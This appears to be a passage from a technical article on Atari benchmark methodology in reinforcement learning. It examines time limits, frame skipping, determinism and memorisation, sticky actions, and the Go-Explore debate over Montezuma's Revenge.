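Differences in time limits can also produce scores that look impossible. The highest published score that Toromanoff and colleagues found for the game Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. They judged this score almost certainly wrong because no agent seemed able to score that much in 30 minutes, which would require nearly 1,300 points per second.

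Their objection assumes a 30-minute limit. An agent that never dies could reach 2.3 million points in a longer game. The score would then be genuine but not comparable with scores from 30-minute games. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the paper on C51, an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their average, contains the same mistake. An erratum was later added to that paper.

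One such score can distort an average over many games. The human tester in the DQN paper scored 29,028 on Atlantis, compared with 22,188 for random play in Toromanoff and colleagues' table. If random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%, 2,311,815 points is a human-normalised score of about 33,500%. Atlantis alone would add almost 590 percentage points to a mean over 57 games.

### Games that never finish

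The ALE has a time limit because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, play cannot continue until someone serves. Many agents learn that doing nothing is safer, because random play loses far more points than it wins. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, DQN and both new methods scored exactly 0.00 on Tennis, which is what an agent that never serves would get. Random play scores about −23.9 and the DQN paper's human tester scored −8.3, so an agent that never serves has a human-normalised score of about 153%.

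Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a time limit does not solve this problem, because agents still learn to do nothing, and that the limit spoils the results on other games. They also point out that people set the world records over several hours, so no agent could match them in 30 minutes.

When they removed the limit, however, they found faults in the emulator. BattleZone consistently reached a state in which the game neither ended nor gave any reward, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. Yar's Revenge did the same less often. A single hang could ruin a training run, because the agent would spend the rest of it in a game it could not affect. They found these faults by chance and expect other games to have them too.

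They therefore proposed ending an episode after five minutes, or 18,000 frames, without any reward, and otherwise not limiting playing time except for a practical ceiling of 100 hours. This rule ends hung games and stalled tennis matches but lets a successful agent keep scoring.

The proposed rule also has weaknesses. In Bank Heist, the agent learned to keep collecting the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. The rule would not stop this, because every bonus restarts the five-minute clock. In games with rare rewards, the rule might stop an agent that was exploring slowly but sensibly. It allows 4,500 decisions without a reward, and Machado and colleagues note that an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first reward in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

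A single 100-hour game also takes 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the standard training budget. An agent that survived that long during training would see little of the game's opening, and averaging its score over 100 complete games would take more than ten times that budget.

### True endings and cut-offs

Time limits also affect learning if the software treats a cut-off as a true ending. Machado and colleagues define a terminal state as one that the agent cannot leave and that has a value of zero. Game over fits this definition, so the future term should be 0. When a time limit stops the game, the agent could still have scored, so the software should restart the game but keep the future term.

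| Event | Could the agent have scored more in this game? | Future term for the full game |
|---|---|---|
| The last life is lost | No | 0 |
| An earlier life is lost | Yes | γ max Q(s′, a′) |
| The time limit stops play | Yes | γ max Q(s′, a′) |

Suppose the researcher's clock stops an Atlantis agent in a situation worth 20. The correct future term is 19.8. If the software uses 0 instead, the agent learns that its last action ended all future reward, although the action didn't cause the cut-off. The screen doesn't show the clock, so the network receives targets near 19.8 and targets of 0 for pictures that look the same, and its estimate ends up between the two.

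The error is usually small with long limits, because a 30-minute limit affects at most one decision in 27,000. A five-minute limit can affect one in 4,500. Gymnasium now returns separate signals, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off, so that a learning algorithm can treat the two differently.

A deadline can also be part of the task. If the goal is to score as many points as possible in five minutes, later points don't count, so a future term of 0 is correct at the deadline. The agent then needs to know how much time is left, because a risky move may be sensible in the last few seconds but not at the start. Boxing already works this way, since its matches end after two minutes and the screen shows the clock.

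## How much depends on repeating each action for several frames?

DQN's designers adopted frame skipping to save computing time, but the number of frames per action also affects what the agent sees, how precisely it can act and how far ahead it looks.

### Which frames reach the network

Suppose the agent takes four actions in a row, starting at frame 1. With the standard settings, the software handles the 16 frames like this:

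| Action | Frames it lasts | Frames discarded | Frames merged into one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Second | 5–8 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Third | 9–12 | 9, 10 | 11, 12 |
| Fourth | 13–16 | 13, 14 | 15, 16 |

The network then receives the four merged pictures together, but not the other eight frames. After the next action, the software drops the oldest picture and adds one made from frames 19 and 20, so successive inputs share three of their four pictures. Castro describes the same arrangement, although the formula in his paper places the three older pairs one frame too early.

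Merging two neighbouring frames captures any object that the console draws on every other frame. Some games draw objects less often, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. If a game drew an enemy only on frames 1, 5, 9 and 13, the enemy would never appear in the network's input.

### What the agent cannot see

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that one picture of the screen does not show the whole situation in a game. They therefore defined the state as the full sequence of pictures and actions since the game began, which let them apply standard reinforcement learning theory. DQN receives only four pictures, so the theory describes an agent with more information than the one they trained. If an enemy left the screen half a second ago, DQN has no record of it. A longer skip spreads the four pictures over more game time but leaves wider gaps between them.

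Castro tested both settings by training DQN on five games with different skips and different numbers of stacked frames, using five seeds for each. Both settings had a large effect on scores. He takes this as evidence that the ALE is only partly observable if each frame is treated as the state. The stacking result supports that conclusion better than the skipping result, because changing the skip also changes how often the agent can act, which would alter scores even in a fully observable game.

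The 2019 experiments by Hessel and colleagues also suggest that the standard stack of four frames leaves out useful information. Their agent with a memory received single, unmerged frames and had to handle the flicker without help, yet it scored higher than the same agent with the standard stack. It also received colour and sharper images, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

### A longer skip means a longer horizon

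DQN discounts rewards once per decision. A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is its horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 decisions when γ is 0.99. With a skip of four, 100 decisions last 400 frames, or 6.7 seconds. If a researcher changes the skip but keeps γ fixed, the horizon in seconds changes in proportion.

| Frames per action | Decisions per second | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | Weight of a point 10 seconds away | γ that discounts game time as DQN does |
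|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.7 s | 0.002 | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7 s | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 26.7 s | 0.69 | 0.961 |
| 20 | 3 | 33.3 s | 0.74 | 0.951 |
| 60 | 1 | 100 s | 0.90 | 0.860 |
| 180 | 0.33 | 300 s | 0.97 | 0.636 |

An agent that acts at every frame with a discount factor γ of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a point scored ten seconds later. That alone might make it play badly, even if deciding so often did no other harm.

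Hessel and colleagues point out that the horizon also affects the size of returns, which in turn affects the learning rate. Suppose an agent earns one point every four frames indefinitely. With a skip of four, its discounted return is about 100. If it acts at every frame with the same γ, the return is about 25, so the training targets are a quarter as large. A fair test of frame skipping therefore has to adjust γ, and perhaps the learning rate too.

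### Holding an action for three seconds

One early test avoided the problem of discounting by judging neural networks on total score. *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) evolved the networks instead of training them by Q-learning. Its method, Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), keeps a separate population of candidate neurons for each position in the network's hidden layer and breeds the ones that work well together. The networks received the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels.

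Braylan and colleagues tested four frame-skip values on six games. They counted only the skipped frames, so a skip of 0 means a decision at every frame, and a skip of 180 means one about every three seconds. They ran each combination of game and skip five times, for 200 generations of 100 episodes each. The table gives the best skip for each game and compares ESP's score with those of DQN in 2013 and HNEAT, an earlier evolutionary method that acted at every frame.

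| Game | Best skip for ESP | ESP | HNEAT | DQN, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 |

Pong and Breakout need precise paddle movements, so the networks did better in them when they made decisions more often. In Breakout, networks with a skip of 180 always scored 0. Longer skips worked better in the other four games. Braylan and colleagues suggest that longer actions made the networks try a wider range of behaviour, and freed them from learning what to do in every intermediate situation.

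The most surprising result is for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. A skip of 180 was the best of the four tried with this method, but HNEAT scored higher while deciding 60 times a second. The paper also claims the best results to date on Q*bert and Space Invaders, but the Q*bert claim depends on extra training. After 150 generations, when HNEAT's run ended, ESP had reached only 2,020 on Q*bert, less than HNEAT's 2,165.

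The scores overstate typical performance, because each is the highest that any network had achieved in a single episode by that generation. They show that the skip strongly affected what ESP could find, but are a poor guide to how reliably its networks played.

### The price of inertia

Repeating each action for several frames must limit the best possible play, since an agent that chooses at every frame can always choose the same action again. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) explains why an agent that is still learning may benefit anyway.

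They define a game's price of inertia as the most an agent can lose by repeating an action for one extra frame:

Δ = max [Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, aa)]

Here Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a for one frame and playing perfectly afterwards, and Q\*(s, aa) is the value of taking it for two frames first. In Breakout, moving left for one frame too long does no harm while the ball is far away, but it could lose a life if the paddle has only just reached the ball. Because the maximum covers every situation and action, one such moment is enough to make Δ large for the whole game.

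In this analysis γ applies to each frame instead of each decision, so a longer skip leaves the value of later rewards unchanged. If every action lasts d frames, perfect play loses at most

Δ (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

With DQN's skip of four and a matching γ of about 0.9975 per frame, this comes to roughly 300Δ. Intuitively, the agent repeats its action for three extra frames at each of about 100 decisions.

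Frame skipping helps by giving the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. If its action values are wrong by up to ε, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate can lose roughly 2ε / (1 − γᵈ), because it may choose badly at every decision within its horizon. That is about 800ε if it acts at every frame and 200ε with a skip of four. If ε is the same in both cases, skipping has the smaller worst-case loss when 300Δ + 200ε < 800ε, which means Δ is less than about 2ε. Frame skipping should therefore help a poor learner more than a good one.

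These bounds don't show which skip length is best. With ε fixed, their sum favours the longest possible skip if Δ is below about 2ε, and no skipping otherwise. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expect intermediate skips to work best, and their experiments support this better than the bounds do.

In Acrobot, an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip passes a certain height. The standard version allows five decisions per second, and the agent learned best when it held each action for three steps. Holding actions longer shortens the horizon, measured in decisions, so Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues checked whether lowering the discount factor γ would work as well. Lowering it from 1 to 0.99 cut the average time to finish by 11.8 steps, to 95.6. Holding each action for five steps without discounting did better, so a shorter horizon does not explain the whole benefit.

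The effect was larger in a simulated soccer task, where the agent helped defend a goal and made about 100 decisions per episode. An agent that chose an action at every step did only modestly better than random play, while one that repeated each action for 32 steps outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup simulation competition in 2010 and 2012. The researchers had tuned the other settings for the agent that chose at every step, which makes its poor result more convincing.

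### Letting the agent choose the skip

A single frame skip may be too long for some moments of a game and too short for others. In Seaquest, a submarine low on oxygen must travel straight up for some time, but one under attack from several directions needs quick turns. Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016), in *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, gave DQN two versions of every action, one lasting four frames and one lasting 20. They enlarged the network to handle the extra actions, and enlarged the comparison agents' networks by the same amount.

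| Game | Always 4 frames | Always 20 frames | Choice of 4 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,450 | 1,707 | 10,458 |
| Space Invaders | 1,189 | Not tested | 2,796 |
| Alien | 2,085 | Not tested | 3,114 |

The agent chose the long version for 70% to 79% of its decisions. Since those actions last five times as long, they filled more than 90% of the playing time. But on Seaquest, an agent with only long actions scored less than a fifth as much as the agent with both, so the occasional quick reactions were necessary. The best skip also depends heavily on the learning method, since ESP did better on Seaquest with skips much longer than the 20 frames that did poorly here.

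Two features of the experiment favoured the flexible agent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured training in decisions, and an agent that often holds an action for 20 frames sees about three or four times as much play in the same number of decisions. The method as described also discounts rewards once per decision, however long the action lasts. Rewards that follow a long action are therefore discounted too little for their delay, which raises the estimated value of long actions.

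Hessel and colleagues largely avoided both problems when they compared three versions of their agent in 2019. One acted at every frame, one held each action for four frames, and one learned how long to hold each action, up to six frames. They measured training in frames, and all three agents learned their own discount factors, so the agent that acted at every frame could lengthen its horizon if that helped.

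The agent with a learned skip did almost as well as the one with a fixed skip of four. The agent that acted at every frame did about as well as both for the first 100 million frames, then levelled off while the others kept improving until training ended at 200 million. In Ice Hockey, Robotank, Double Dunk and several other games, its progress stopped quite abruptly. It also needed far more computing time, since it made four times as many decisions as the agent with the fixed skip.

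Hessel and colleagues suggest that repeating actions helped the other agents explore. Another possible reason is that all three agents learned from stretches of 150 decisions. These cover ten seconds of play with a skip of four but only 2.5 seconds when the agent acts at every frame, so that agent may have had more trouble connecting actions with distant consequences. The early results suggest that acting at every frame is not a handicap at first, and an experiment that stopped at 100 million frames would not have shown the difference.

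### When two skips multiply

An agent's actual frame skip can differ from the number in a configuration file. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the current version of each game, such as "ALE/Breakout-v5", repeats every action for four frames by default. "BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4" uses each action for one frame, and some older versions pick a number from two to four at random. Researchers often add a wrapper with its own skip of four, which raises a v5 game's total skip to 16.

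In 2026 experiments, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* tested a bonus for actions that were common in an agent's best episodes. Its agents made 10 million decisions per game, a fifth of the 50 million made by the published agents in the comparison. But those decisions covered 160 million frames, four-fifths of the usual 200 million. The paper warns that the comparison does not show greater sample efficiency.

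The longer skip also makes the new method's score hard to interpret. Its median human-normalised score on 49 games was 148.4%, against 82.0% in published results for PPO, the algorithm it builds on. The new agent also used a larger network. In a separate comparison on ten games, with the larger network and 16-frame skip for both agents, the medians averaged 146.6% with the bonus and 142.7% without it. Most of the gap from the published PPO results therefore probably comes from the setup. All the paper's runs used the same skip, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap the skip caused.

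Nested skips can also defeat frame pooling, which is meant to preserve objects that appear only on alternate frames. A standard wrapper merges the last two pictures it receives from the game. If the game already returns only every fourth frame, those pictures come from frames 12 and 16 instead of 15 and 16. Both are even-numbered, so an object that appears only on odd frames still vanishes.

Some libraries now guard against this mistake. The Farama Foundation's preprocessing wrapper for Gymnasium raises an error if the game already skips frames, and Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* page carries a warning.

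### Reflexes, exploration and planning

Frame skipping limits an agent's reflexes differently from how biology limits a person's. The emulator waits while the network chooses, so an agent with a skip of four can respond within four frames, or 67 milliseconds, to anything it sees. People usually need about 200 milliseconds or more. Braylan and colleagues note that a long skip can rule out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes, such as those earlier researchers had seen in Beam Rider and Video Pinball. Even so, a 16-frame skip does not reproduce human reactions. The agent can still respond instantly to an event just before a decision but, unlike a person, cannot release the joystick halfway through an action. A fixed delay between each picture and the agent's response would match human reactions more closely.

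The skip also affects how much an agent can discover by chance. Suppose a submarine must travel up for 20 frames to reach the surface, and the agent picks randomly among 18 actions. With a skip of 20, its next choice has a 1 in 18 chance of getting it there. With a skip of four, it must pick "up" five times in a row, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1.9 million. The effect was milder in the soccer experiment, where random play defended successfully in 10% of episodes when each choice lasted one step and 15% when it lasted 128. When an exploration method works well at one skip, part of its success may therefore be due to the skip.

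Claims about long-term planning have a similar weakness. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's weak results on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies. A minute of play contains 900 decisions at DQN's usual skip but only about 20 at a skip of 180. With longer skips, ESP beat DQN's 2013 scores on all three games using networks without memory or explicit planning.

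## Did agents learn to play, or memorise a sequence of moves?

In the original ALE, an agent could earn a high score without using the screen. Each game always started from the same state, and the same joystick commands always led to the same result, so a list of commands that earned 5,000 points once would earn the same score every time. A fixed list like this is an open-loop policy. A closed-loop policy picks each action in response to what is on the screen, which is what people usually mean when they say a program has learned to play. Because the games were deterministic, a high score alone did not show which kind of policy an agent had learned.

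### Why the games repeat exactly

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) reports that programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a routine that produces a fixed but random-looking series of numbers. The cartridge stored the starting number, so the series never changed. But the game moved along the series once per frame, even on the title screen, so where it was when play began depended on how long the person took to start, which was unpredictable. Other games drew their randomness from the player's moves. River Raid, for example, used randomness to make its enemies harder to predict.

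A program can start after exactly the same number of frames every time and repeat its moves perfectly, so a game can't rely on differences in the player's start time or moves to make each run different. Resetting a console can also leave different values in its timers and memory, but Machado and colleagues explain that the ALE contains code to prevent this and guarantee a single starting state.

### The Brute

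In 2015 Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this determinism. It could not try every sequence of moves, because there are far too many. If each action lasts five frames, a five-minute game contains 3,600 decisions, and with 18 actions available at each one, there are about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ possible games.

The Brute instead builds a tree of the games it has played. Each node stands for a complete history h, meaning every action and picture since the start, and each branch is an action. The value of taking action a after history h is

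q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

where r is the reward, h′ is the longer history that results, and the maximum is over the next actions b. An action that the Brute has never tried counts as minus infinity. One attempt is enough to learn r and h′ exactly, because the same attempt would always turn out the same way. After each game, the Brute works backwards from the last move and updates the values along the path.

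Suppose the Brute's first game goes "left, left, fire" and earns 10 points, and a later one goes "left, right, fire" and earns 30. The value of opening with "left" rises from 10 to 30, and the Brute repeats the second sequence until a random deviation scores higher. It deviates rarely, and less often at nodes it has visited many times, so it mostly explores a few promising sequences. It cannot apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one, because two histories that differ by a single early move lie on separate branches of the tree.

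Machado and colleagues report that this crude method beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own test, under a different protocol, it beat DQN on two of five games. They also cite Braylan and colleagues' evolved networks as agents that reached leading scores by memorising.

### Two evolved agents under noise

Hausknecht and Stone looked for a kind of randomness that would expose memorisation without hurting other agents. They compared two agents produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. Memorizing-NEAT evolved in fully deterministic games, while Randomized-NEAT evolved in games where a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.005 at each frame, or about 90 times in five minutes. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in deterministic games but tolerated noise better.

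They then ran both agents on 61 games under three kinds of noise:

- Up to 499 "do nothing" actions at the start changed memorizing-NEAT's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They also badly hurt randomized-NEAT.
- Random actions drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores even at a probability of 0.005.
- Random repeats of the previous action hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

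Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions, so its tolerance of them was expected. Its tolerance of random repeats is better evidence, because it had not evolved with those. The result for random starts is less relevant to the usual Atari test, since 499 frames is more than eight seconds and DQN's evaluation used at most 30 idle actions. Hausknecht and Stone also ran each condition only once per game.

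DQN's published scores are unlikely to have come from replaying a fixed sequence of moves. In the 2015 evaluation, DQN chose its action at random in 5% of its decisions, or about 225 times in a full five-minute game, and each random action lasted four frames. Memorizing-NEAT's performance collapsed under much less noise than that.

### Ways to add randomness

Researchers have tried several remedies, and Machado and colleagues compare their strengths and weaknesses:

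| Method | What varies | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The number of idle actions before play | The game is deterministic afterwards; no effect in Freeway |
| Human starts | The position from which play begins | The game is deterministic afterwards; scores from different positions are not comparable |
| Random actions | Which action the emulator carries out | One wrong move can be fatal |
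| Random frame skips | How long each action lasts | The agent cannot react during an action; discounting becomes random |
| Sticky actions | When a new action takes effect | Agents lose some control over timing |

An agent that knows only one sequence fails with no-op starts. But a choice of 0 to 30 idle actions gives at most 31 starting positions, and an agent could memorise a sequence for each. The Brute still does well under this protocol, and also with human starts if the set of positions is limited. Human starts can also lower the maximum score in games such as Pong, where a full game allows 21 points but a late starting position allows fewer.

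Random actions disrupt play throughout the game, but they can make an agent fail even when it is playing well. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and can lose a life with one hop in the wrong direction. Random frame skips change only the timing. OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used them, but every new action still took effect immediately, so agents could react with no delay.

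In some more complex environments, such as Minecraft, unpredictable delays between the agent and the game add randomness. These delays discourage memorisation, but they vary between computers, so other researchers cannot reproduce the results exactly. With a fast enough connection, the game becomes deterministic again.

### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and evaluation. At every frame, the emulator repeats the action from the previous frame with probability ς, usually 0.25, and otherwise carries out the agent's chosen action.

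Suppose the agent has been moving left and now chooses "right". For "right" to start exactly k frames late, the emulator must repeat "left" k times in a row and then accept the new command. The probability is therefore

P(delay = k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς)

With ς at 0.25, "right" starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 18.8%, two frames late in 4.7% and three frames late in 1.2%. The emulator has a 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, chance of blocking it for four frames, which is a whole decision at the usual frame skip. The mean delay is ς / (1 − ς), or one third of a frame, which is less than six milliseconds.

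The preprint of *Revisiting the ALE* swaps the two probabilities in the formula, printing it as (1 − ς)ᵏς. That version would give a mean delay of three frames and block a new action for a whole decision about 32% of the time. The published paper has the correct formula.

Once "right" has started, it becomes the previous action, so further repeats change nothing until the agent chooses something else. The agent can also switch to a different action while it waits for one to take effect. In Q\*bert, it can choose "do nothing" before its character lands near the edge, and the old command will probably stop in time. With a fixed random delay, the old command would continue until the delay ended and might carry the character off the pyramid.

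These small delays soon disrupt an agent that relies on exact repetition. The chance that 20 changes of action all start on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Each delay can produce a slightly different picture and therefore a new history in the Brute's tree. The Brute has no values for a history it has never seen, so it chooses at random from there.

### Do sticky actions harm only memorisers?

Machado and colleagues intended sticky actions to leave the games' difficulty unchanged for agents that did not exploit determinism. They tested this with the Brute, DQN and Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm that they gave hand-designed features describing the positions of coloured shapes. Each agent trained for 50 million frames with a frame skip of five, and its score is the average over its last 100 training games.

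| Game | Brute: deterministic | Brute: sticky | Sarsa: deterministic | Sarsa: sticky | DQN: deterministic | DQN: sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

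With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and changed by less than 3% in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute.

That conclusion is too generous to Sarsa, which scored lower with sticky actions in all five games. Its score fell by 19% in Space Invaders and 18% in Asterix. The 140-point drop in Space Invaders is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than seven times its standard error, calculated from the reported spread over 24 trials. DQN had only five trials per condition, too few to settle whether its drop in Asterix was real. Sarsa beat DQN in the deterministic version of Space Invaders but lost to it when sticky actions were added.

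Sarsa's losses don't prove that it was memorising, since sticky actions might also make the game harder. A late shot, for example, can miss a moving target. Agents trained with sticky actions could be tested in the deterministic game to help separate the two explanations. If their Space Invaders score rose from 583 to about 723, the added difficulty would explain the loss.

Other evidence suggests that the noise also makes ordinary learners perform worse. Hausknecht and Stone argued in 2015 that randomness from outside the game "will necessarily degrade the performance of a learning agent". Machado and colleagues compared their 60-game results with earlier publications and found that their scores for both DQN and Sarsa were lower in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Late paddle movements could explain the lower scores in Breakout and Pong, although other settings also differed between the publications.

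Sticky actions can do much more harm to agents that explore out of curiosity. BYOL-Explore gives an agent a bonus when it predicts the consequences of its actions badly, which draws it towards unfamiliar places. Random repeats may disrupt this method because they keep producing outcomes that the agent cannot predict, even in familiar rooms. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reported that, with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress through Montezuma's Revenge when curiosity was its only reward, and did only slightly better when it also received points. A modified version, BYOL-Hindsight, explored most of the rooms in both cases. The two methods did equally well without sticky actions. The experiment used three seeds, but the failure was severe enough to show that a collapse under sticky actions is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

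### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

In November 2018 researchers at Uber announced that they had solved Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which ordinary agents rarely leave the first room. The announcement started a dispute about whether agents must face randomness during training or only during testing.

*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes a method with two phases. In the exploration phase, the program shrinks each picture to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and groups pictures that then look identical into one "cell". It keeps an archive of cells, with the best sequence of actions that led to each. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new cells to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces an open-loop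 sequence, meaning a fixed list of actions that doesn't depend on what appears on the screen during playback.

The program returned to a cell by loading a saved copy of the game. Replaying the stored actions would also have worked, because the game was deterministic, but the program solved the first level 45 times faster by loading.

The second phase, robustification, trained a neural network to play from the screen, using the stored sequences as demonstrations instead of the human play that imitation learning usually requires. The researchers began each game with up to 30 idle actions so that the network would not depend on one exact starting point.

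The resulting networks averaged 35,410 points, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier method. Another version used hand-written code to read the player's position, room, level and number of keys from the pixels, and defined cells by those values. Its networks averaged 469,209 points, and some passed two million. Go-Explore also averaged over 21,000 points on Pitfall, where the researchers knew of no earlier algorithm that had scored above zero without human demonstrations.

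### The objection and the reply

Critics objected that Go-Explore had made the problem easier. Julian Togelius, who studies AI for games, told The Register that it "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead" (*Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, 2018). He pointed out that the method exploited a deterministic game that the program could reset at will. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI added that the real world is not deterministic and does not pause while an agent computes its next move.

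MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic ’80s video games* (2018) reported a similar objection from Alex Irpan, a Google engineer who doubted the approach would transfer well from simulated robots to real ones. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford, called the results very impressive and thought such work could have a big impact in robotics.

On 3 December Lehman and colleagues replied, distinguishing randomness in testing from randomness in training. They agreed that tests should be random, and wrote that they had followed the no-op convention without knowing that the field was moving to sticky actions. They then tested their existing networks with sticky actions and no further training. The average score fell from 35,410 to 19,540 without the hand-written cell information and from 469,209 to 72,543 with it. The post swaps the two new scores, almost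 certainly by mistake, since sticky actions would otherwise have doubled the weaker network's score.

Networks that coped with random starts lost 45% and 85% of their scores when their actions were sometimes slightly delayed, so the critics were right that the original test was too easy. Both networks still beat the previous record. On 12 December the researchers reported that adding sticky actions to the robustification phase had brought the averages back up to 33,836 and 281,264.

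The researchers defended training on a deterministic game on practical grounds. Engineers often have a simulator, and someone who needs a robot to find disaster survivors cares whether the final robot is reliable, not whether its training was random. Training directly in the real world can't be made deterministic, so the researchers proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. They conceded that another method, Random Network Distillation, held the record for training with randomness throughout.

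Their argument is sound for someone who wants a working controller, but it doesn't make the score a fair comparison between exploration methods. Random Network Distillation had to explore the rooms with unreliable actions, whereas Go-Explore could return perfectly to any place it had reached.

### Exploring with randomness throughout

A later version, policy-based Go-Explore, did not need saved games. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trained a network to return to a chosen cell by playing, following the best known chain of cells towards it. The network could also help explore after it arrived, which eventually led to the discovery of over four times as many cells as random actions did. This version can handle randomness throughout training.

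| Version of Go-Explore | Randomness in training | Randomness in test | Without hand-written cell information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | No-op starts, second phase only | No-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, retested | No-op starts, second phase only | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| December 2018 | Sticky actions, second phase only | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
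| 2020, saved games | Sticky actions, second phase only | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| 2020, policy-based | Throughout | Sticky actions | Not tested | 97,728 |

The highest scores also depend on the time limit. The 2018 team raised the limit to see how far its best networks could go, while the 2020 average of 1,731,645 came from games that stopped after 400,000 frames.

*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported the best earlier result with sticky actions, 11,618 points. Its agent faced sticky actions throughout two billion frames of training. Policy-based Go-Explore scored more than eight times as much, which shows that the method can work when the game is not deterministic. But it had hand-written information about position, rooms and keys, which the earlier agent lacked. Every version in the table uses this information, the deterministic search,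 or both, so how well the method would do without either is unknown.

*First return, then explore* also extended the case against deterministic testing. Its exploration phase found sequences of moves that beat the human reference score on all 55 games the researchers tried. On about 46 of them, the sequences also beat the best published algorithms, although those algorithms were tested with sticky actions and the sequences were not. In the original ALE, an agent can therefore reach superhuman scores on all 55 games by replaying fixed sequences of moves, without looking at the screen.

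On 11 difficult games, Ecoffet and colleagues used the sequences as demonstrations to train networks that could handle sticky actions. The networks scored higher than the sequences on seven games, partly because training improved on the demonstrations. They scored lower on three, including Gravitar, where the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

Later agents have trained with sticky actions from the start. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a Berzerk score of 45,730 for its agent, MEME, after one billion frames, and 197,376 for Go-Explore after ten billion. The gap is weak evidence of which agent explores better, because Go-Explore had ten times as much play and a deterministic search.

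### What sticky actions leave untested

Sticky actions test whether an agent can recover from small timing errors, but an agent can pass without responding to the screen. Hausknecht and Stone note that random repeats have no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action. Holding each action for longer also reduces the noise. An agent that chooses a new action every four frames makes 4,500 changes in five minutes, and about 1,125 of them start late. If it chooses every 180 frames, it makes 100 changes, and about 25 start late.

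An agent can also memorise a route and learn just enough to stay on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rooms, ladders and keys are in the same places in every game, even with sticky actions. A network trained on Go-Explore's sequences must recover from a mistimed jump, but it never has to find a key in a room it hasn't seen.

Some of these networks learned more than a route. With the hand-written cell information, the exploration phase solved about nine levels of Montezuma's Revenge on average, while the 2018 networks averaged 29. The levels after the third are nearly identical apart from the timing of events, so this is evidence that the networks could adapt to new timing, but not that they could adapt to new rooms. On Pitfall, one network reached 64,616 points after training on a sequence that had earned 22,505, and Lehman and colleagues credit this to skills it reused in new situations.

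Changing a game's rules or colours would test adaptation more directly. Hausknecht and Stone suggested two-player games, where an opponent can force the agent into positions it has never practised.

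## What does "human-level" mean on Atari?

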